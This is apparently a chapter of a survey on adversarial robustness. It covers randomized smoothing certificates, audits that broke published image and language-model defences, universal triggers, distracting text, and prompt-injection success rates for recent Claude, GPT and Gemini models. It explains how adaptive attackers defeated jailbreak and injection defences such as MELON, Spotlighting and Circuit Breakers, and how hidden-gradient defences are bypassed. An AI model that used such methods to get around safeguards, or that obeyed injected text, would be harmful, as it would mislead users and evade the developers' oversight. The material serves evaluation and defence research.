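Adversarial training can also do harm even when accuracy and robustness don't conflict. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang, 2022) analysed a task in which one coordinate, equal to r/2 or −r/2, determines the label and the others are noise. The attacker can change only the useful coordinate, and by too little to reverse its sign, so the true rule is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. But when a linear classifier had fewer training examples than dimensions, adversarial training made it less accurate both on clean inputs and under attack.

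This happens because adversarial training moves every training example towards the boundary between the classes. With a training budget of ε, the gap between the classes in the useful coordinate shrinks from r to r − 2ε, while the noise stays the same. In one simulation with r = 12 and ε = 4.5, the gap shrank to 3 and the classifier relied much more on noise. Clarysse and colleagues saw the same effect on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could cover a two-by-two-pixel patch. Adversarial training increased errors under attack when the training set was small and reduced them when it was large. A loss of accuracy after adversarial training is therefore weak evidence that accuracy and robustness conflict in the data themselves.

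### What kind of learner can succeed

Learning theorists also study which sets of classifiers are learnable whatever the distribution. They usually measure a set's complexity by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For example, the rules that label a number positive if it lies above some threshold have VC dimension 1, because they can give one point either label but can never label the lower of two points positive and the higher one negative. Without an attacker, learning is possible for every distribution exactly when the VC dimension is finite, and picking the member with the fewest training errors is then enough.

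Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this recipe can fail under attack. A proper learner must choose a classifier from the set, while an improper learner may build another classifier, such as a majority vote of several members. They constructed a set with a VC dimension of at most 1 that no proper learner can learn robustly. For any proper learner and any number of training examples, there is a distribution on which some member of the set is perfectly robust, but the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of choosing a classifier with a worst-case risk above 1/8.

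The construction starts with points whose neighbourhoods do not overlap. Every classifier labels these points correctly but makes errors in some of their neighbourhoods, and no two classifiers are wrong at the same place. A learner can reject classifiers that fail near its training points, but it cannot tell which of the others fail near points it has not seen. A majority vote of any three of these classifiers is correct throughout every neighbourhood, because at most one of them is wrong at any given place.

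Montasser and colleagues then proved that voting works for any set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension and any perturbation set. An improper learner can come as close as desired to the worst-case risk of the best classifier in the set. It trains classifiers on many small groups of examples and selects them so that, for every permitted change to every training example, at least five-ninths are right. It then combines a smaller selection of them by majority vote. The number of examples in their bound can grow exponentially with the VC dimension, but it grows far more slowly for linear classifiers.

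Standard adversarial training is a form of proper learning, because developers choose the parameters of one fixed network design. If it fails on some task, an improper learner might still succeed. But the theorem assumes that the learner can find a robust classifier for each small group of examples, however much computation that takes. The result that proper learning can fail also concerns the worst case over all distributions, so it does not show that proper learning fails on photographs.

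A less demanding goal can make proper learning possible again. Raman, Subedi and Tewari (2023) show in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that proper learning is possible for every set of classifiers with a finite VC dimension when the penalty rises gradually with the share of perturbations that cause an error. If a classifier is instead allowed to fail on a fixed fraction of each input's perturbations, proper learning can still be impossible, whatever the fraction. Part of the difficulty therefore comes from scoring each input as either a pass or a fail.

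### Checking one network exactly

An exact verifier can show whether a particular network will withstand a particular attack, which none of these theorems can do. It determines whether any permitted change to a given input alters the network's output.

Exact verification takes so much computation because networks switch between different linear functions. Many networks consist of units that output zero when their input is negative (off) and otherwise output it unchanged (on). Once the verifier knows which units are on, the network is linear and easy to check. But if the permitted changes can switch 100 units on or off, there are up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) combinations. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but they still can't handle large networks. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) reported that no exact method had worked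 on networks with more than about 100,000 units, and that even networks of that size needed a kind of training that limited what they could learn.

Conservative methods are faster but sometimes give no answer. One common approach computes a range for each unit that is certain to contain its value, and passes these ranges from layer to layer. If the label is the same everywhere in the final range, the proof is complete. If not, the network may still be robust, because the ranges can be much too wide. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, one unit computes x, and another computes −x. Their sum is always zero, but adding the two ranges gives −2 to 2. Such errors build up over many layers, and in 2019 no method of this kind worked on networks large enough for ImageNet.

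### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues avoided analysing the inside of the network by building a new classifier around it. To label an image x, the smoothed classifier g adds Gaussian noise to many copies of x, runs the original network f on each one and returns the most common label:

g(x) = the label c with the highest Pr[ f(x + noise) = c ]

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the probability of the most common label and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that g gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

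R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In practice, p_B is set to its largest possible value, 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.25 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 0.58. The same relation linked a linear model's errors in noise to the distance of its nearest error, but here it guarantees a minimum distance to any change in the smoothed classifier's prediction.

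The proof compares two clouds of noisy images. When an attacker moves x by δ, the cloud of noisy copies moves by δ as well. The two clouds overlap, so the most common label cannot suddenly become rare. The probability of that label falls fastest if f has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move, in which case it becomes

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ )

where ‖δ‖ is the L2 size of the move. In the example, the probability falls from 99% to 87% after a move of 0.3 and reaches 50% at 0.58. No other network could do worse, so the label is safe up to that distance. A network with such a boundary is possible, so nobody can prove a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

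The theorem makes no assumptions about the network, so it applies to networks of any size. But the network has to label noisy images well. Ordinary networks often do not, so Cohen and colleagues added noise to the training images.

Nobody can compute p_A, the probability of the most common label under noise, exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimated it. It used 100 noisy copies of the input to guess the most common label, then another 100,000 to find a lower bound that p_A almost certainly exceeds. The chance that a stated radius was too large was at most 0.1%. If the lower bound was not above one half, the procedure gave no answer.

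The number of copies limits the radius. With σ = 0.25, if all 100,000 copies receive the same label, the certified radius is about 0.95. With 100 copies, it is at most about 0.38. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds on a single graphics card. At that rate, the usual test set of 50,000 pictures would have taken about 64 days, and Cohen and colleagues certified 500 of them. Labelling a picture without certifying it needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds.

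### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate at least that large. Cohen and colleagues obtained these results on ImageNet in 2019:

| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2.0 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
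| 3.0 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

More noise allows larger certificates but hides details the network needs, so clean accuracy falls. A radius of 1.0 is small for a photograph. It allows an attacker to change 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

The best ImageNet model on RobustBench classifies 59.68% of images correctly under attack with an L-infinity limit of 4/255. This figure is not directly comparable with the certified ones, which use L2 distance. Changing all 150,528 values of an image by 4/255 produces an L2 distance of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table. If every value changes by the same amount, an L2 certificate of 0.5 covers a change of only about a third of one brightness step.

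For the same model and perturbation set, the true worst-case accuracy lies between the certified accuracy, which a better proof can raise, and the accuracy measured under attack, which a better attack can lower.

### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the stated perturbation set. An L2 certificate of 0.58 gives no protection against the small white square described earlier, which has an L2 size of about 12, or against a rotation that changes many pixels. A certificate also guarantees only that the label stays the same, even if the perturbation changes what the picture shows, as in the MNIST tests with people.

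A system in use has access only to the image it receives, which an attacker may already have altered. A certificate of 0.58 for that image guarantees that the original would get the same label if the attacker moved it by less than 0.58. If the attacker moved it further, the altered image can have a valid certificate for the wrong label. Certified accuracy is also an average over randomly chosen originals, so an attacker who can choose the original may pick one without a certificate.

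A smoothed classifier can refuse to answer, which gives attackers another target. Even within the certified radius, an attacker can push an image to a point where the noisy copies split almost evenly between two labels. The classifier then often gives no answer, which is enough for an attacker who only wants to make the system useless.

### Certificates for text

Gaussian noise suits pixel values but not words. *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) describes a form of smoothing that allows other kinds of noise, including noise for discrete data. The guarantee depends on how much the noisy versions of two inputs differ.

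For text, the noise could hide words at random. Suppose a filter labels prompts as harmful or harmless, and each word has a 90% chance of being hidden before the filter reads it. If an attacker replaces k words, the filter's input changes only when at least one of them is visible, which has probability 1 − 0.9ᵏ. If the filter labels 90% of the masked copies of a prompt as harmful, replacing four words can lower this share by at most 34 points, to 56%, so the majority label stays the same. Replacing five words could lower it to 49%, so the label is guaranteed for at most four replacements.

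The filter in this example has to recognise a harmful prompt from about a tenth of its words. A certificate for four replaced words also covers very few jailbreaks, because an attacker can rewrite the whole prompt or add several paragraphs to it.

Certifying a model that writes free text is harder still. A classifier has a fixed list of labels, so a proof can show that the label it assigns does not change. A language model can refuse the same request in many ways, so its developer must first define which answers count as refusals. If another model classifies the answers, the certificate also depends on that model's accuracy.

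Random changes can still be a useful defence without a certificate. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* includes SmoothLLM, which defends a language model against jailbreaks by running randomly altered copies of each prompt through it. One test measures the attack success rate with just two copies, which requires one extra query. Such a test shows how well the defence works against the jailbreaks the researchers tried, but an attacker who knows about the random changes can look for a prompt that still works despite them.

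## What happens when published defences are attacked again

Researchers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defences, so others have repeatedly checked the robustness claimed for published defences by designing new attacks against each one. Four large studies of this kind between 2017 and 2025 covered 44 defences and detectors, and the new attacks at least partly defeated all but two.

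### Ten detectors

A detector tries to reject inputs that an attacker has altered, without changing the classifier. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They considered an attacker who did not know a detector was in use, one who knew its design but not its trained parameters, and one who knew everything about it.

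Six of the ten defences did much worse than expected even against an attacker who did not know about them. One had caught 99% of the images made by simple attacks. Against a stronger attack, the best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and also rejected 28% of ordinary images.

Other detectors worked until the attacker took them into account. Grosse and colleagues trained a digit classifier with an extra label for attacked images, and it caught 98.5% of those made against an undefended network. When Carlini and Wagner ran the same attack directly on the defended classifier, it succeeded on every digit, and the average L2 change rose only from 2.05 to 2.26. Another detector relied on the border pixels of MNIST digits, which are almost always exactly zero and which attacks usually changed slightly. An attacker can evade it by leaving the border alone, and it did not work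 on CIFAR-10 photographs.

The best detector Carlini and Wagner tested ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected an image if the answers varied too much. Their first attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the altered images. After they redesigned the loss function, the attack succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 it needed changes about five times as large as before, though still too small to see, and they considered this the only detector they had not completely broken.

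### How a defence can hide the gradient

Most attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, so a defence that makes the gradient useless can look robust even when all the errors remain. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways this happens.

The simplest way for a defence to block gradient-based attacks is to include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1, to the nearest tenth. A tiny change to a pixel at 0.43 leaves the rounded value at 0.4, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent does not move. But a change of 0.03 takes the pixel to 0.46, which rounds to 0.5. Small changes can therefore still cause an error, and rounding has enlarged this one from 0.03 to 0.1.

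An attacker can get around a rounding step in a defence by running each image through the real defence but computing the gradient as if the rounding step returned its input unchanged. The gradient is slightly wrong, but over many iterations it is usually good enough to find an error.

A defence can also hide the gradient with randomness. If it resizes each image at random, a gradient computed for one size may not help with the next, so the attacker averages the gradients over several random draws. Other defences clean an image by running a network on it many times. The gradient can shrink to almost nothing or grow extremely large over so many steps, so the attacker replaces these steps with a simpler approximation.

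A paper's own results often show signs of hidden gradients. Repeated small steps should work at least as well as a single step, an attack with no size limit should always succeed, and a white-box attacker should do at least as well as a black-box one. A defence called thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, failed the last of these checks. Its inventors reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack, but only 67% on adversarial images made using a different network.

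### Conference defences in 2018 and 2020

Athalye and colleagues audited nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven hid the gradient, and the auditors broke six of these completely and one partly.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, then audited thirteen newer defences from three conferences. By then, nearly all researchers tested their new defences against attacks designed to break those defences, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Tramèr and colleagues still broke all thirteen. The table gives examples from both audits.

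| Audit | Defence | Data | Claimed accuracy under attack | Re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| 2018 | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| 2018 | Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| 2018 | Cleaning images with a generative model | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 45.8% | 47% |
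| 2018 | A variant of adversarial training, smaller budget | CIFAR-10 | 16% | 15% |
| 2020 | Keeping only the largest values in each layer | CIFAR-10 | 13.1% | 0% |
| 2020 | The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 50.0% | 0.16% |
| 2020 | Several networks with an error-correcting code | CIFAR-10 | 57% | under 5% |

Only the two forms of adversarial training held up. Adding another defence could make an adversarially trained network less robust. Adding thermometer encoding, for example, lowered accuracy under attack from 47% to 30%, probably because it also weakened the attack used in training, so the network learned to resist only weak attacks.

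One detector added noise to each image and rejected the image if the network's scores changed too much. It caught standard attacks because they push the network's confidence unusually high. Tramèr and colleagues searched for altered images whose scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class, which cut the detection rate from the claimed 71.4% to zero. Another defence misclassified the same unaltered digit on 5% to 10% of attempts, so an attacker could resubmit the digit until it was misclassified.

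No single attack worked against all thirteen defences, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that this kind of testing cannot be automated. A fixed collection of attacks such as AutoAttack is therefore a minimum standard. They also contacted the team behind each defence. All but one team agreed that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

### A defence broken by one character

Two of the audits had already described hidden gradients in detail, but papers that rely on them still pass peer review. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini ran the published code of a defence from a leading computer-security conference. The defended classifier labelled 92% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. When he ran the inventors' own attack on a sample of images, accuracy rose to 100%. An attack should not make a classifier more accurate, so Carlini changed one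 character in the attack code to reverse the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 5%.

The defence appears to be SABRE, which filters noise out of an image before classifying it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes the same change to SABRE's attack code and reports a final accuracy of 4%. This was the fourth version of the code that Carlini had broken. In the first, the inventors' test replaced a usable gradient with a poor estimate, and restoring the real gradient cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%. The inventors then added rounding steps in two later versions, one of which used a substitute gradient that pointed away from the errors.

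Carlini's attacks also got past SABRE's rounding on CIFAR-10, succeeding every time. On MNIST, where the second version of SABRE made every pixel fully black or white, his attack succeeded only 21% of the time. Schmidt and colleagues had already shown that rounding pixels to black or white makes networks that classify digits more robust, but SABRE's finer rounding of photographs only hid the errors.

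SABRE's inventors replied that they had taken "adaptive attack" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that they considered designing new attacks on SABRE outside the scope of their paper. They had also reported about 93% accuracy with a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey. They accepted that this is possible in theory but answered that no attack method is guaranteed to find such a change. This is a weak justification for the figure, because an attacker can submit the grey image without searching.

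### Who chooses second

The dispute over SABRE was partly about what counts as an adaptive attack. Athalye and colleagues define one as an attack built after the defence is completely specified, by someone who uses knowledge of the defence and is limited only by the threat model. A static test instead uses attacks fixed before the defence is known.

Write D for the defended system and a(x) for the altered input that attack a produces from x. Let A be the set of attacks the threat model allows, and a₀ the attack used in the static test. The two kinds of test then measure different quantities:

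Static(D) = Pr over x [ D fails on a₀(x) ]

Adaptive(D) = max over a in A of Pr over x [ D fails on a(x) ]

As long as a₀ is one of the allowed attacks, the adaptive failure rate is at least as high as the static one. If A includes every way of choosing a permitted change for each input, the adaptive rate is the worst-case risk defined earlier.

The gap can become very large when developers adjust a defence until it passes a known test. Let L(D, a) be the share of inputs on which attack a beats defence D. Then

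max over a of min over D of L(D, a) ≤ min over D of max over a of L(D, a)

In a static test, the developer can choose a defence after seeing the attack, but a security claim has to hold when the attacker chooses an attack after seeing the defence. Suppose there are two attacks and two filters, and each filter blocks a different one of the attacks. A developer who knows which attack is coming can pick the filter that blocks it, but an attacker who knows which filter is in use can pick the other attack and always succeed.

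The developer could toss a coin to choose a filter for each input. An attacker who cannot see the result would then succeed only half the time, which helps explain why randomness made the best detector of 2017 harder to beat. But tossing a coin does not help if a third attack gets past both filters. Carlini and Wagner found such attacks by searching for images that fooled many random versions of the network at once.

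The attacker must also be allowed to attack again whenever the defence changes. Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a held-out test set, which loses its value once a developer has used it to improve the model.

### Twelve language-model defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that language model researchers have forgotten this lesson. Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known jailbreaks or prompt injections, or with a general attack program not adapted to it.

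The audit covered twelve defences, chosen to represent four approaches. Three add instructions or markers to the prompt, three train the model on attacks, four use a separate model to filter inputs or outputs, and two run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly does not know about. The auditors used gradient attacks, a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks, a search in which a language model revised earlier attempts, and human participants. For each defence they picked the methods they thought most likely to work, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

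Most of the original papers reported attack success rates (the share of tasks on which the attacker reaches the goal) near zero. In the audit, the rate was above 90% for most defences. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist jailbreaks, failed on every task in the test. Attacks on Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, had a reported success rate of 2% on a static test and 96% under the adaptive search.

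The best-known comparison involves two defences that change the prompt. Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The auditors tested both on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which a model handles tasks such as email and travel bookings while reading text that an attacker may have planted. Static attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. But the 1% is for Spotlighting combined with Meta SecAlign, which already had its own protection. The results for two other models, both from 2025, show how much the gap varies:

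| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The static attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so every defence would have scored perfectly in a static test on that model. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defences add no robustness. Their adaptive results fit that conclusion for Gemini 2.5 Pro but not for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. With about 80 tasks, that drop is probably too large to come from the choice of tasks alone, although the attack's search also varies from run to run.

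PIGuard blocked more attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro than the other defences did, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed from 74% to 39%.

The results for MELON show most directly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the model a second time with a different request and looks for actions that appear in both runs. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded on 76% of tasks without any information about how MELON worked, and on 95% when the auditors gave it a full description.

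#### The competition

More than 500 people took part in an online competition with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. People and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defence. At least one participant succeeded on all 29 combinations when results are pooled across people, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours people, because many of them tried each challenge and the search had a single run. Three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

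The success rate per submission was much lower. With MELON, between 0.0% and 2.4% of submissions succeeded, depending on the model, compared with 1.9% to 11.1% without it. These figures appear to count an attack only if the model also completed the user's own task, which is a stricter rule than in the rest of the audit. MELON lowered the rate on five of the six models, but an attacker who can keep trying needs only one successful submission.

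### Limits of the audits

An audit can show that a defence fails, but not that it is secure, so even the re-measured figures may overstate the defence's robustness. The audits are also not fully independent of one another, because Carlini is an author of all of them. The shared authorship matters less for successful attacks, which others can easily check.

The auditors did not choose defences at random, so their results do not give a failure rate for defences in general. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences that illustrated different ideas, but reported on all of them. Athalye and colleagues left out two defences with proofs. Nasr and colleagues left out a group of language-model defences that plan all their actions before reading any untrusted text. Planted text cannot change such a plan, so the attacks would certainly have failed in most of the test scenarios. These defences suit only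 some tasks, because an assistant often has to read a message before it can decide what to do.

Among defences without a proof, adversarial training has the best record. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes it as robust in practice, but notes that it scales poorly to large models and does not protect against kinds of change that were absent from training. The best result on RobustBench rose by about eight points between 2020 and 2024, so Carlini was slightly too pessimistic when he said in his talk that progress on CIFAR-10 had levelled off after 2020.

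Auditors also allow themselves a lot of computation. One of the 2020 attacks computed 20,000 gradients at each of 100 steps, or two million per image. Athalye and colleagues defend this practice by arguing that a defence is no more robust just because an attack on it takes ten seconds instead of one. Many attacks needed little computation anyway. The language-model audit allowed 800 queries per task, but the median successful search needed between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. The assumption that attackers have full knowledge of the model is more questionable, because a defence that fails against a white-box attacker might still stop someone who can only send inputs. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) examines this possibility by testing nine defences against adaptive black-box attackers of varying strength.

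When an audit fails to break a defence, that is weaker evidence that the defence works for a language model than for an image classifier. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, point out that image attacks have a clear goal, a limited set of changes and a gradient to follow. Attackers of language models can write anything, and people still find attacks that automated methods miss. Carlini said he could tell within two days whether an image defence works, but doubted anyone knew how to do the same for a language model. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat an audit on the same system.

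## Experiments on language models and models that read images

Researchers began attacking programs that process language years before the first chatbot jailbreaks. The early experiments used tasks with known correct answers, so a successful attack was about as easy to verify as one on an image classifier. Most recent experiments test whether an attacker can get an answer the model is supposed to refuse to give, or take control of a model that is working for someone else.

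### Distracting sentences and trigger words, 2017 to 2019

Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, tested programs that answer a question by copying a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. They added to each paragraph a sentence that resembled the question but did not answer it. In one example, the question was which quarterback had played in a certain Super Bowl at age 38, and a leading program correctly answered John Elway. After Jia and Liang added a sentence about an invented quarterback in an invented game, the program gave the invented quarterback's name.

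To make these sentences, software swapped words in the question for similar or opposite ones and turned the result into a statement with a fake answer. Paid workers corrected the grammar and removed any sentence that contradicted the right answer. The attacker then tried up to five versions on the program and kept the one that produced the worst answer. Jia and Liang tested 16 published programs this way, and the average F1 score, which measures word overlap between a program's answer and the correct one, fell from 75.4% to 36.4%.

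Four of the programs were also tested against attackers that searched to different degrees. These programs averaged about 76% on the original paragraphs. Adding one approved sentence, chosen at random without querying the program, lowered the average to 43%. Adding whichever of up to five approved sentences lowered the program's score most brought the average down to 31%. When the attacker could add any ten words, grammatical or not, and query the program thousands of times, the average was 7%.

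People's scores fell much less, from 92.6% to 89.2% with one random added sentence and to 79.5% when only the worst result from up to five versions of each question counted. Jia and Liang attribute much of the larger drop to ordinary slips, because more versions give people more chances to make a mistake. They also checked 100 of one program's failures by hand and found only one in which the added sentence might count as an answer.

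The reading comprehension models that Jia and Liang tested failed because they missed important differences in the text, a weakness Jia and Liang call overstability. Invariance attacks exploit the same weakness in networks that read digits. Image classifiers usually fail in the opposite way, by reacting to changes that do not matter.

Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, looked for a few words that would change a model's output on almost any input. The attacker chooses a trigger t once and adds it to every input x, aiming for

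max over t of Pr over x from D [ h(t + x) = the attacker's label ]

An attacker who could choose a different trigger for each input would do at least as well as one who used a universal trigger. But a universal trigger is easy to share, and people who copy it need no access to the model.

Language models represent each word as a list of numbers, so Wallace and colleagues could use the gradient to estimate which replacement words would most help the attack. They tried the best candidates on a batch of inputs and repeated the process. Adding three words cut one classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%, and adding ten cut it to 13%.

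In another task, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. A single added word reduced one model's accuracy on sentences that follow from 89.5% to 0.03%. The same word reduced the accuracy of a second model, which the researchers had not used to find the word, from 90.9% to 0.5%. Accuracy on contradictory sentences fell by only 8 to 19 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The added words matched known biases in the dataset, which suggests that the models relied on individual words that tended to appear with a particular label.

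Wallace and colleagues also found triggers that made GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, write racist text. Like today's jailbreaks, this attack was meant to produce forbidden output.

### Distracting text and newer models

Those experiments used small models, most of them trained for a single task. Current language models are far more capable, but irrelevant text can still mislead them. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models on 2,766 problems from 11 datasets, adding a random document, an unrelated chat, or a misleading passage that a language model had written for the particular question.

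The average score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with random documents, 62.5 with unrelated chats and 48.0 with misleading passages. Lee and colleagues used a harmonic mean, which gives extra weight to the lowest scores. The ordinary average fell less, from 80.2 to 57.0 with misleading passages. Gemini's score fell only from 87.7 to 83.2 on competition mathematics, but from 87.3 to 37.4 on questions that combine facts from several documents.

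Lee and colleagues report drops of "up to 80%" in leading models, but that figure comes from a small model with 8 billion parameters, whose ordinary average fell by about 45%. They did not adapt the passages to each model, so an attacker who searched for the worst passage could cause larger drops.

In *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), irrelevant documents lowered the model's scores on factual questions by 30% to 40%, and training on similar examples reduced the loss to 10%. Nobody had optimized the documents in this test against the model.

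A false statement in the question itself can be even more damaging. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that four leading models each answered 88% to 96% of ordinary questions about recent news correctly. When the questions contained a factual error, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 only 19%, barely better than guessing among six options. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

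### How text differs from pixels

An attacker can raise a pixel value from 100 to 101, but cannot change a word by a similarly small amount. Even the closest substitute for a word can change what a sentence means. In the word lists that Jia and Liang used, the television network ABC is close to its rival NBC, but a statement that is true of one can be false of the other. A paraphrase, meanwhile, can replace every word and keep the meaning. Limiting the number of changed words therefore does not preserve the correct answer as reliably as tightly limiting the change to each pixel does for most photographs.

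The gradient is also less useful for text. It predicts the effect of a tiny change to the numbers that represent a word, but replacing the word changes those numbers much more. The prediction is often wrong, so the attacker has to test many candidates. Rando and colleagues describe such searches as extremely inefficient and close to random search.

Text is harder than images even when there are fewer possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 words, far fewer than the 10³⁷⁸⁰ images within the usual pixel limit around one CIFAR-10 photograph. But those images all look nearly the same, and the gradient guides the search among them. The prompts include every request, story and argument that fits in 100 words, and an attacker can always write a longer one.

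### Prompt injection after repeated attempts

Attackers can usually try more than once, so a success rate for a single attempt understates the risk. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The rate rose to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. Rates for competing models such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 were as high as 92%.

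If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently had a 4.7% chance of success, an attacker would succeed within ten attempts 38% of the time and within 100 attempts 99% of the time. The measured rate for 100 attempts is much lower, at 63%, probably because some scenarios are harder to attack than others. For example, if attacks never worked in 37% of scenarios and worked 7.5% of the time in the rest, the rates for one, ten and 100 attempts would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly as measured. But attacks might instead succeed very rarely in the harder scenarios, which would only show up after thousands of attempts. The single-attempt rate alone is therefore not enough to predict how well a model will withstand a persistent attacker.

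The success rate of attacks also depends on the model's task. VentureBeat reports figures from the system card, or safety report, that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded. When the model controlled a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. Additional safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%.

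Newer models do considerably better on a newer benchmark, which Anthropic developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI. The figures below come from the Claude Opus 5 system card, as quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and from a summary by TechFeed.

| Model | Success on one attempt | Success within 15 attempts |
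|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 43.9% |

The large differences between models call for caution, partly because Anthropic published the comparison and makes the models that did best. The benchmark has only 28 scenarios, so if all of them count equally, one scenario with a 56% success rate could by itself produce an average of 2.0%. It also uses 1,130 attack patterns that work widely, which makes it closer to a static test than to an attack designed for each model. In the audit by Nasr and colleagues, adaptive attacks did far better than static ones. TechFeed reports that this benchmark replaced an older one that Claude models had nearly saturated,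 so the figures for Opus 4.5 and Opus 5 are not comparable.

Anthropic tested its browser extension with an adaptive attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts in each environment. Attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 8.0% of the time without safeguards and 1.4% with the latest ones. These rates are shares of individual attacks, so the chance that an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts could be much higher than 1.4%.

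The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 browser agents in 129 scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of the ones attackers use, the true share of vulnerable scenarios could be as high as about 2.3% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). Attackers do not choose scenarios at random, so the real risk could be higher. The article also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

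VentureBeat compared the safety documents of four companies after the release of Opus 4.8 in May 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how attackers' success rose with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score against known attacks for GPT-5.5, and Google published no prompt-injection results for Gemini 3.

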